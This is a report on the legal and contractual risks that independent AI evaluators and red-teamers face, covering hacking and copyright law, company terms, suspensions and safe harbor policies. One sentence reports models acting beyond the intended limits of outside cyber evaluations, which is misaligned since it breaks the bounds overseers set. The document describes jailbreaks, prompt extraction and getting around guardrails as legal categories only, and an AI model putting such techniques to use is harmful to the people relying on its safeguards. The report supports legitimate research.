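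X also sued Media Matters in other countries. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that X pursued defamation claims in several places for 15 months before Media Matters tried to bring them together in San Francisco. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that a California judge then blocked the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long. Online work can be read almost anywhere, and many countries protect critics less than the United States does. An evaluator who gets a foreign claim should find a lawyer quickly, even if she thinks the claim is absurd.

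Companies may also claim that a report reveals trade secrets. This claim is unlikely to apply to ordinary chatbot replies, which the company sends to its customers. It is a more serious worry for an evaluator who publishes a model's hidden instructions.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law, generally makes it unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure" that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress had in mind measures like the encryption on DVDs, but software is also a copyrighted work, so the ban covers locks on computer programs. Breaking the lock is enough to violate the ban, even if the person copies nothing illegally.

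Anyone injured by a violation can sue and choose a fixed award of $200 to $2,500 for each act, without proving a loss. If a court treated each of 500 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, the minimum award would normally be $100,000. Prosecutors can charge only people who broke the law willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which would exclude most volunteers.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. Like the Justice Department's policy, it leaves a gap, because testing for racial bias is not normally security research.

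### The 2024 decision on AI research

In 2023 AI researchers asked for an exemption of their own. The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) opened three rounds of public comment on that year's new proposals. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Starts Rulemaking on New AI, Repair Exemptions* (2023) reported that these included access to generative AI models to study bias. The idea grew into a proposed exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, would have let independent researchers get past digital locks to look for bias, harmful outputs and similar problems.

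The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, made much of the argument for the exemption. It said the exemption would cover only computer programs and only people doing good-faith research under set conditions, according to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*. Academic researchers also supported the proposal. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors enforce these laws, and some members of Congress wrote letters calling for specific protections for AI research.

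Opponents called the proposal too broad, said it rested on a "sparse, undeveloped record", and saw it as a late attempt to stretch the security research exemption to generative AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists Shayne Longpre, who led the 2024 safe harbor paper, as a speaker alongside representatives of HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council. Copyright owners and the bodies that license encryption for DVDs and Blu-ray discs also sent representatives, and both have an obvious interest in keeping permissions to break digital locks narrow.

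The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, would have supported an AI exemption modeled on the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. NTIA (2024) complained that companies often use digital locks for purposes unrelated to copyright, and gave the example of software vendors "resisting research that could uncover product flaws".

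The Register, Shira Perlmutter, nevertheless recommended against the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian refused it in October 2024. She accepted that trustworthy AI is important, but concluded that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201, and thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to help, as Law360 reports. The Office also found too little evidence that section 1201 was deterring this research. An official said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

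The researchers lost, but the Copyright Office's reasoning helps them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three common techniques that the Office said do not, on their own, violate section 1201: using prompts to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how many requests a user can send. A company that threatens a red teamer under section 1201 for any of these would have to argue against the Office's reading of the law.

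The Office's view does not bind courts, though they may well find it persuasive. It also covers only section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban may be lawful under that section but still count as unauthorized access under the CFAA if the company has clearly told the person to stay away.

The refusal leaves a gap for researchers who need to break a digital lock. Suppose a phone app contains an encrypted model that sorts job applicants, and a researcher decrypts it to test for bias. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, section 1201 probably still forbids this when the purpose is not security. Perlmutter's main reason for refusing the exemption does not really apply here, because the digital lock is the obstacle.

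Her reasoning is more convincing for chatbots that people use online. An exemption could have removed only the threat of a section 1201 lawsuit. Companies could still have closed evaluators' accounts or sued them for breach of contract, which most evaluators worry about more.

### The next round

The tenth round of this process is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026) reports that the security research exemption is among those set for renewal. Renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030.

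The Office also received 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions and grouped them into ten classes for comment. Gayed describes only some of the ten, including captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, and none of those he describes is about AI evaluation. Supporters must send their evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and final replies are due on March 22.

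Companies have tried to use section 1201 against automated access to websites. Google sued SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results and sells access to them. Masnick and Dark Helmet (2026), in *dmca 1201*, report that a judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile it. Such cases could affect evaluators who send thousands of prompts by program and have to get past a tool that blocks bots. If a court decided that such a tool is a digital lock, evaluators could rely less on the Copyright Office's reassurance about request limits.

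### Documented cases and feared ones

Companies have sued people for getting around AI guardrails, but the known defendants were not independent evaluators. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that allegedly used stolen customer credentials to make harmful images with its AI service. In 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, alleging that someone there had posed as a medical professional and used prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions.

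Both companies relied on the CFAA and section 1201, among other laws. The OpenEvidence case is more worrying for evaluators because red-teamers also commonly use false identities and clever prompts. The main differences from red-teaming are that a competitor stood to gain commercially and that OpenEvidence accused it of taking trade secrets.

OpenAI has also described prompting as hacking. After the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement, OpenAI said in a 2024 court filing that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, by which it meant using prompts that made ChatGPT repeat the newspaper's articles. OpenAI did not ask for damages over the prompts, but the filing suggests how a company might describe a red teamer's work in a lawsuit between them.

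Researchers who study social media have faced more direct action. In 2020 Facebook demanded that researchers at New York University stop using a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political advertisements they saw. It disabled the researchers' accounts the next year. Reddit said it would make legal demands of the Zurich researchers who had secretly posted AI-written comments. X sued two nonprofits.

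For evaluators who only prompt chatbots, most of the evidence is about researchers' fear of legal action. Tim Boucher, an artist who tests AI systems, told the Copyright Office that the lack of a clear safe harbor has "a real chilling effect" on such work. The colleagues described by Longpre and his coauthors, who had chosen tamer subjects, had similar worries. These accounts are good evidence that researchers are anxious, but weak evidence that companies are likely to sue them.

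The absence of lawsuits is also hard to interpret. Companies may think that suing a critic would look worse than the criticism, and closing an account is much cheaper. But people may also have been too afraid to run some of the tests most likely to provoke a lawsuit. An unaffiliated researcher has to consider how much she could lose as well as how likely a lawsuit is, since defending even a weak case could cost her more than the whole evaluation. Some companies have promised not to sue good-faith researchers, and this promise is most valuable to those who are unaffiliated.

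### The example study

The ratings below are rough estimates of how likely a serious claim is if the hypothetical researcher follows the precautions described so far.

| Type of claim | Part A: 500 prompts | Part B: 200 participants | Part C: donated logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking laws | Low | Low | Very low |
| Breach of contract | Low to moderate | Low | Low |
| Section 1201 | Very low | Very low | Very low |
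| Defamation | Low | Low | Low |
| Claims by people in the study | None | Moderate | Low |

In Part A, she gives a false age and asks about self-harm, which may well breach the terms. A lawsuit is still unlikely, because the company would struggle to show any loss other than from her published findings. She should invent a teenager and never use a real person's name. The risk under the hacking laws would become moderate if she opened another account after receiving a legal letter. It would also rise if she came across other users' data and kept exploring.

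In Part B, her participants are the most likely to have a claim against her. A participant who became suicidal after a session could sue her for negligence, arguing that she failed to take reasonable care. A signed consent form would help show that she had warned them, but it would not excuse careless supervision. Her rules for ending sessions and the clinician on call are therefore also her best legal protection. She has no university insurance, so she should ask about buying her own before she recruits anyone, especially if she plans to include lonely or distressed people.

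The chatbot's developer has less to complain about in Part B if participants use their own accounts and talk naturally. It could still accuse her of persuading them to break its terms if, for example, she told them to give false ages.

In Part C, the hacking laws hardly apply if donors download their own chat histories and send them to her, because she never touches the company's computers. A browser extension that copied conversations as they happened would be riskier, as the New York University case suggests. A donor's friend or relative could sue her for invasion of privacy if she published private details that identified them. A court could also order her to hand over the logs in someone else's lawsuit, such as a divorce. Deleting names when the logs arrive and the text soon afterwards reduces both risks, but she must not delete anything after she learns that a court may want it.

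## What do AI companies' terms allow, and what happens when they are broken?

An evaluator who breaks an AI company's terms is much more likely to lose her account than to be sued. Most large developers forbid at least some of what red teamers do, such as getting around a model's safeguards. Some make exceptions for researchers, but the company being evaluated decides who gets them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

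OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using its services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards" but don't define either phrase. A copy of the policies from October 2025 already contains the ban on unsolicited testing, so that ban is at least a year old.

OpenAI's ban on probing systems without an invitation is more naturally read as including tests of its own models, because the next item on the list protects OpenAI's own safeguards. But OpenAI may have meant only to stop people from using ChatGPT to probe other companies' systems. The same policy permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", though in a passage about training rival models, so this probably doesn't cancel the ban. The rules fairly clearly allow researchers to measure how well ChatGPT translates Portuguese, but probably not how often it gives a teenager advice on self-harm.

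OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, require accurate information at registration. They forbid users to extract replies "automatically or programmatically", get around usage limits or bypass safety measures. Developers can use software to send prompts directly to a model through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), but OpenAI's agreement with API and business customers also restricts data extraction. Results from the API may not hold for the ChatGPT app, which adds features such as parental controls.

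Anthropic's consumer terms for Claude prohibit scraping, bypassing protective measures, and automated access without an API key or explicit permission. They also forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". This clause makes no exception for true criticism, so read literally, it could cover an accurate report that embarrassed the company. However, Anthropic would seriously damage its own reputation if it used the clause against a careful critic.

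As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions a verification program with its own entry criteria. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's rules for suspending API customers. The table compares the two companies.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Bans "unsolicited safety testing" and getting around safeguards | Bans bypassing protective measures |
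| Automated prompts | Through the API | Only with an API key or explicit permission |
| Publishing results | Welcomes research on its API, but may act on work about security or misuse | Bans conduct that it reasonably believes harms its reputation |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for chosen partners | Verification program; special contracts for some governments |
| Grounds for suspension | Breach of terms, legal duty, or risk of harm to anyone | Similar grounds, or any reason with 30 days' notice (API) |
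| Appeal | To OpenAI | To Anthropic |

OpenAI's November policy forbids using its models' output to train competing models, including evaluation output that someone later supplies for training. This could affect evaluators whom OpenAI probably did not have in mind. For example, an evaluator who publishes 500 scored replies cannot stop a rival laboratory from training on them. OpenAI would probably object only if she had supplied the replies for that purpose, but she could attach a notice forbidding their use to train competing models.

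The policy also requires OpenAI's approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models. A nonprofit that built a website where volunteers could test several chatbots would therefore need permission from one of the companies it was testing.

### Publishing results

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research publications about its API, partly because OpenAI wants outsiders to find weaknesses in its models. But OpenAI may take "appropriate actions", which the policy does not specify, over publications about security or misuse. The policy is probably out of date, since its sample wording still refers to GPT-3, a model from 2020, but the current terms require users to follow it.

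Under the policy, people who post a model's replies on social media must not share anything that violates OpenAI's content policy or may offend others. Such replies are often an evaluator's most important findings. Publishing them in a research report is safer, because the policy's section on research has no such rule.

### Google, xAI, Meta and Midjourney

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five restricted "platform abuse", which often included breaching guardrails and getting around bans. The researchers concluded that the terms would prohibit red teaming, despite its importance. Their comparison does not show how often the companies enforce these terms.

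Google's rules were the hardest to find, because it had separate terms for the Gemini API, its other APIs and generative AI in general. A December 2024 revision of its generative AI policy lets Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. This is more permissive than OpenAI's wording, but Google still decides who qualifies. xAI's January 2025 policy allowed people to bypass safeguards only if they belonged to an official red team or had xAI's permission.

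Davidson and colleagues found that xAI, unlike the other four companies, had no specific rule against harmful content such as bullying or suicide material. Someone who asked its chatbot Grok about self-harm might therefore break fewer written rules than someone who asked ChatGPT, though xAI could still object to a jailbreak.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's and Midjourney's terms prohibited common red-teaming methods, such as jailbreaks. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

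Terms can also restrict how researchers analyze their data. Anthropic forbids building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A researcher who asked Claude to judge participants' moods from their conversations would have to argue that her study was about safety. OpenAI bans using its services to classify people by their social behavior or personal traits, which may rule out some ways of labeling donated chat logs.

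Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, which would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with appropriate ethical oversight. This would help universities most. To qualify, an unaffiliated researcher might have to pay a commercial board for a review that the law doesn't require.

### The 2024 survey

Longpre and colleagues checked whether seven AI companies had usage policies, offered access to more than a model's final output, ran researcher access programs, paid for reports of security flaws, and promised researchers legal protection. They also checked how each company enforced its rules. All seven had usage policies, but only OpenAI and Meta offered access beyond final outputs.

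| Company | Explained how it enforces its rules | Gave reasons for blocking users' prompts | Had an appeals process | Researchers reported suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Inflection | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No |

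Cohere's terms allowed adversarial testing of its API, which they called "intentional stress testing", if testers reported harmful results immediately and used them only to document the test responsibly. OpenAI was less clear, and when researchers emailed it to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy, they got no reply.

Midjourney suspended the most researchers, according to the survey. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost of new accounts soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

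These reports show that suspensions happened, but not how common they were. They are as informal as the paper's other evidence, and Southen co-wrote the paper. It omits details of most other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot check whether each suspended user was testing responsibly. It also lacks the data to compare suspensions with the number of researchers who ran similar tests without trouble. The researchers themselves thought OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

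Some practices have improved since then. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* now says the company may give users reasons for a decision and will reverse it if an appeal succeeds. Anthropic has an appeal form. But many outsiders still face the choice that Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* described, which is to wait for an access program to answer or risk their accounts.

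### Suspension and appeal

A company can distort a tester's results without suspending her account. According to a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic may also slow down the account of a user who breaks its rules, and may block or change the model's replies. If a tester sends 100 alarming prompts to study how Claude treats a distressed teenager, the later replies might instead reflect how it treats a suspected rule-breaker. She can partly check for this by repeating some early prompts at the end and comparing the replies.

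When OpenAI decides on a penalty, it considers how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. Counting earlier violations is reasonable for ordinary misuse but bad for evaluators, because a good test repeats the same kind of prompt many times. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended fast-track appeals for researchers. Faster appeals would help, since a model may change or disappear while a researcher waits.

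An evaluator who loses her account has little chance of compensation. OpenAI's terms make payments nonrefundable unless the law requires a refund, and limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. Consumer law in the European Union and the United Kingdom may entitle some users to more.

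Most disputes with OpenAI must go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account. OpenAI can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse". Organizations also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if other people bring claims over the organization's use of its services. A small nonprofit might therefore want its staff to ask a lawyer before testing under its name.

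### Researcher access programs

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, and OpenAI particularly wants to support people with limited funds. It reviews applications every three months. Successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for the credits, which expire after a year.

This program is one of the few that an unaffiliated evaluator could plausibly join, and $1,000 would pay for a lot of text prompts. But it doesn't protect her account from suspension. Participants must still follow the usage policies, and OpenAI invites anyone it suspends by mistake to appeal. The application lists red teaming among its areas of interest, but the usage policies forbid unsolicited safety testing, so an applicant should describe her prompts in detail and ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that they are allowed.

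OpenAI also invites some safety testing through temporary private campaigns. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that jailbreaks are outside OpenAI's public rewards program for safety issues, but researchers can apply to join private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

### Verified users in security and biology

Other programs give approved users a less restricted model. OpenAI's Daybreak program, also called Trusted Access for Cyber, reduces the number of refusals security professionals get. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, add a physical security key to their account, and pass an identity check. The program excludes people under 18 and is not available in every region.

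The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on two GPT-6 models. Users need the higher tier, Daybreak Red, for fewer refusals on Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would be able to use Astra's full power.

Daybreak's approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and the usage policies still apply. Daybreak can help someone look for flaws in her own website, but it does not permit her to jailbreak ChatGPT. It also does not cover tests of bias or self-harm advice.

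OpenAI can withdraw access, for example if a user's security settings no longer qualify. In 2026 it removed some approved users because of an error in its own verification process, apologized, and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes losing access after more than a month and then failing the new check. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

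Biology programs are harder for outsiders to enter, and a person working alone could hardly meet OpenAI's conditions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. *Trusted access for biology research* asks these institutions to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on staff access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can take whatever action it considers necessary.

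### Favoritism and the case for screening

Critics accuse companies of favoring researchers they already know or who share their views. Longpre and colleagues give OpenAI as their example, but concede that a backlog of applications may explain why some people never hear back. OpenAI says in its publication policy that it contacts only successful applicants because so many people apply. This supports the backlog explanation, but it also means that rejected applicants cannot tell whether anyone read their proposals.

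Companies have good reasons to screen some users. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that powerful hacking tools should reach defenders broadly, but that access should depend on trust and safeguards. Mistakes can also hurt people outside the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models, some with weakened safeguards, had acted beyond the intended limits of two recent cyber evaluations by outside partners.

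These reasons justify checking who gets access to a model that can help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology. They are much less convincing when someone wants to test whether a public chatbot gives bad advice to teenagers, because any teenager can already send it the same prompts. Requiring an institutional affiliation also excludes careful people who don't have one.

Favoritism is hard to prove without knowing who applied. Companies could answer much of the accusation by publishing how many applicants they accept and reject, and why. They could also let an independent body choose among applicants, as Mozilla recommends.

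### The NYU Ad Observatory

Facebook's dispute with New York University's Ad Observatory is the best-known precedent for a company cutting off researchers. The team's browser extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. In August 2021, after the researchers refused to stop using the extension, Facebook disabled their personal accounts and their access to its research tools.

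Facebook said the extension broke its rules on automated data collection and gathered information about people who had not agreed to share it. The researchers replied that they did not collect private information about users' friends, and that the people Facebook meant were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and supported the researchers.

Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, as a reason for closing the accounts. Two days after the closure, an FTC official wrote that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The official's statement greatly weakened Facebook's best excuse, but did not require it to restore the accounts.

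The closure also interrupted the researchers' other work, including a study of vaccine misinformation, because it removed tools unrelated to the extension. AI evaluators who use one account for everything face a similar risk. They may depend even more on access than social media researchers do, because most chatbot conversations are private and outsiders cannot study them by reading public posts. But a tester who sends only her own prompts collects nobody else's data, so a company would find it harder to claim that it closed her account to protect privacy.

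### When a government cuts off access

Governments can also end an evaluator's access, even if she has followed every rule. In June 2026, days after unveiling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took both models offline to comply with a US directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the government.

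Officials feared that hackers could use such models to attack important computer networks. Many security experts disagreed with the decision on Fable. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, had reviewed an analysis of the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

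The directive targeted foreign users, but Anthropic's response cut off Americans too. An evaluator halfway through a study of Fable would have had to stop, and no appeal to Anthropic could have helped her. Evaluators can limit the damage from such a cutoff by saving every transcript the day they collect it and running the most important prompts first.

### Part A of the example study

If the companion chatbot's terms resemble OpenAI's, the hypothetical researcher's 500 prompts in Part A probably break the ban on unsolicited safety testing, even if she words them politely. She can still avoid several other violations.

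If she registers with her real birth date and mentions the false age only in her messages, her account information is accurate, but she may miss protections that apply only to teenagers' accounts. OpenAI accepts users from 13 with a parent's permission, while most of the companies Davidson and colleagues compared required users to be 18. An adults-only service might close her account because she claims to be 15, which would be a good safety result and worth publishing.

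She should type or paste the prompts by hand if the terms forbid automated extraction. At two minutes each, 500 prompts would take about 17 hours. An API would be much faster, but it might leave out the chatbot's character, memory and age controls, which are a large part of what she wants to test.

Most of her prompts can be things a distressed teenager would plausibly write, such as "I don't want to be here anymore". These do not try to get around safeguards. Prompts that ask for self-harm methods are riskier, and jailbreaks are riskier still, so she should run those last and only if the study needs them.

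The researcher could also ask the company for permission first. If it agrees, she has the best protection available under its terms. But the company might adjust the chatbot before the test, and if it refuses permission, she can no longer claim to have misunderstood the rules. Not asking is reasonable for a small test of ordinary messages.

Some companies have promised not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, so a researcher should check for such a promise before she begins. If a company suspends her account, she should appeal with her study plan and a short explanation of why she sent the prompts, and should not open another account while she waits.

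## What do safe harbor policies promise?

A safe harbor is usually a few sentences in a company's vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for outsiders who look for flaws in its systems. The company lists what researchers may test and promises not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. Software companies developed these policies for security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' passwords. AI developers have been slow to extend them to harmful or biased replies. Even the newest standard text for AI research does not protect a researcher's account from suspension.

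### How a disclosure policy protects a researcher

IBM (2025), for example, authorizes good-faith security research on its systems, waives any terms that conflict with it, and promises not to pursue or recommend legal action. If someone else sues the researcher, IBM will make its authorization known. In return, researchers must report a flaw as soon as possible, exploit it only enough to confirm it, and stop if they come across sensitive data. They must also give IBM a reasonable time to fix the flaw before they publish, and IBM decides what is reasonable.

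These promises deal with different legal risks. The main federal hacking law punishes access without authorization, so a researcher has a good defense if the system's owner authorized her. Waiving the terms removes the claim for breach of contract, because the waived rules no longer apply to her. Permission also matters under section 1201, which bans breaking digital locks without the copyright owner's authority. GitHub, which hosts software projects, covers all three risks. It treats research within its policy as "authorized" under federal and California computer-crime law, gives up section 1201 claims and allows limited exemptions from its site rules.

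Authorization protects researchers more than a promise not to sue, which binds only the company that makes it. A researcher can also show a prosecutor that the system's owner authorized the access. The prosecutor could still bring charges, but would struggle to prove that the researcher broke into a system she had been invited to test. Authorization does not protect conduct that is illegal for other reasons, such as possessing certain images.

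A company can authorize tests only of systems it controls. Many chatbots run on a larger developer's model and on computers rented from a cloud company. The chatbot's maker can permit tests of its own app, but the model's developer could still complain about a jailbreak.

### How common are these clauses?

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as selling AI products. Of these, 96 gave outsiders no way to report a flaw. The other 168 had disclosure policies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. A safe harbor clause appeared in 67% of those 48 policies and 18% of the remaining 120. This implies that only about a fifth of the 264 companies offered researchers any written legal protection.

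The policies also accepted some kinds of flaw much more often than others. Piao and colleagues found that companies treated model extraction (copying a model by querying it) as in scope in 90% of cases, and prompt injection (hijacking an AI system with hidden text) in 71%. The figure was 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations.

The researchers compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most recorded incidents involved harmful content, while the policies focused on technical flaws. The database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, who are more likely to notice harmful content than the theft of a model. Even so, the comparison suggests that many policies leave out the problems the public encounters most often.

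### The 2024 proposal

In a March 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to adopt a legal and a technical safe harbor that would cover research into any flaw, including model replies that a company's usage policy forbids. They published an open letter with the paper. ARVA, a nonprofit that studies AI flaws, endorsed the letter, though an ARVA staff member had helped write it.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would make these promises to anyone who does good-faith research within its disclosure rules:

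- It will not threaten or bring legal action.
- It will make no claim under section 1201 for getting around its technical protections.
- It considers the research authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.
- It waives any terms that would forbid the research, but only for the purposes of that research.
- If someone else sues, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

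These promises cover only civil claims, since a company cannot grant immunity from prosecution.

Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would not limit research merely because the findings might hurt its interests. It would run an access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals. It would also offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts, and reinstate accounts it had wrongly penalized. "Reasonable efforts" is a fairly weak standard, because an automated filter could still suspend a careful tester, for whom the right to reinstatement would matter more.

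Researchers would have duties too. They would test only the systems the policy covers, and avoid invading privacy, disrupting services, destroying data or spoiling other people's use of the product. If a flaw exposed someone else's data, they would stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

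The 90-day delay makes sense for a security bug that criminals could exploit before the company fixes it. It is harder to justify when a chatbot encourages teenagers to hurt themselves, because parents could act on a warning immediately. The proposal does not settle whether a researcher could publish the failure rate right away and hold back only the prompts.

The most important condition, according to Longpre and colleagues, is that companies should not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Otherwise a company could promise protection and then withhold it from anyone whose findings it disliked.

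### HackerOne's two standard texts

HackerOne runs disclosure programs for other companies, including bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It offers customers two standard safe harbors. It launched one of them, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, with the travel site KAYAK, the software company GitLab and Yahoo among the first adopters (HackerOne, 2022). More than half of the hackers in its survey that year had not reported a flaw they found, and 12% blamed threatening legal language. HackerOne earns money when companies run such programs, so it has an interest in this finding.

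In January 2026, HackerOne added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, said the Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security researchers "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

The table draws on HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* and *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, and on its advice to companies about both.

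| Subject | Gold Standard (2022) | AI Research (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Activities covered | Testing for security flaws | Testing or evaluating an AI system for flaws or unintended outcomes |
| Examples of excluded conduct | None in the text | Demanding payment for findings, needless damage, taking sensitive data, building a rival product |
| Company's terms | Waives those that conflict with the research | Exempts the research "on a limited basis" |
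| Reporting | Good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines | Covers research reported to the company |
| Who judges good faith | Not stated; HackerOne advises against the company deciding alone | The same |
| Account suspension | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| How a company joins | On by default for new programs | The company must choose it |

The AI text covers much more of what evaluators do than the Gold Standard, which, like the Justice Department's policy, protects people who access a computer "solely" to deal with security flaws. The AI text omits "solely" and adds "unintended outcome", which could easily include bias or advice on self-harm. But some harmful behavior may be intended. If a companion chatbot pleads with users not to log off, the company might say it built the chatbot to keep people talking, and the evaluator would then have to argue that the behavior is a flaw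 anyway.

Under the AI text, researchers must use their findings primarily to make the system, or the people who use it, safer or more secure. A test of a chatbot for lonely adults fits this condition, but a test of software that employers use to screen job applicants fits less well, because the applicants are not the users. The researcher could argue that a fairer system is also safer, though a company might disagree.

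The reporting condition could surprise journalists and campaigners. An evaluator who publishes without telling the company may have no protection under the AI text, even if she tested carefully.

HackerOne sensibly advises that if a company and a researcher disagree about whether the researcher acted in good faith, they should look to common practice in security research. It also advises the company not to withdraw protection after the fact. But this advice is in HackerOne's guidance and not in the statements researchers rely on, so a company could argue that it never promised to follow it.

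The lack of account protection is the biggest gap. An evaluator could reasonably argue in an appeal that a company that has exempted her from its terms should not suspend her for breaking them, but the company has not promised to accept that argument. The policies also do not rule out threatening letters as clearly as the 2024 proposal would.

### Who has adopted them?

HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced its AI safe harbor text, and there seems to be no public count of them. Evaluators can check whether a company has adopted the text by looking for a badge on its HackerOne page.

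The Gold Standard's record suggests that companies may be slow to adopt the AI text. Pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, found the standard in 171 of 590 programs (29%) in May 2026, three and a half years after its launch. That count covers only the programs visible to the toolmaker's account. Companies have to choose the AI text, so its share is probably lower. Neither text changes which systems a program covers, so a company could display the AI badge and still exclude its main chatbot.

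### Anthropic

Anthropic protects research into security flaws but not into what its models write. In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in good faith. The program covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models.

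Anthropic's safe harbor covers research done "in accordance with this Policy", so an evaluator should not count on protection for anything the policy excludes. The policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, although this might mean only that Anthropic will not pay for them. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety problems, but someone who does so may be admitting that she broke the terms, with no promise about how Anthropic will respond. Anthropic (2026) also lists a bounty program for flaws in its safety classifiers, which may give some researchers a permitted way to test jailbreaks.

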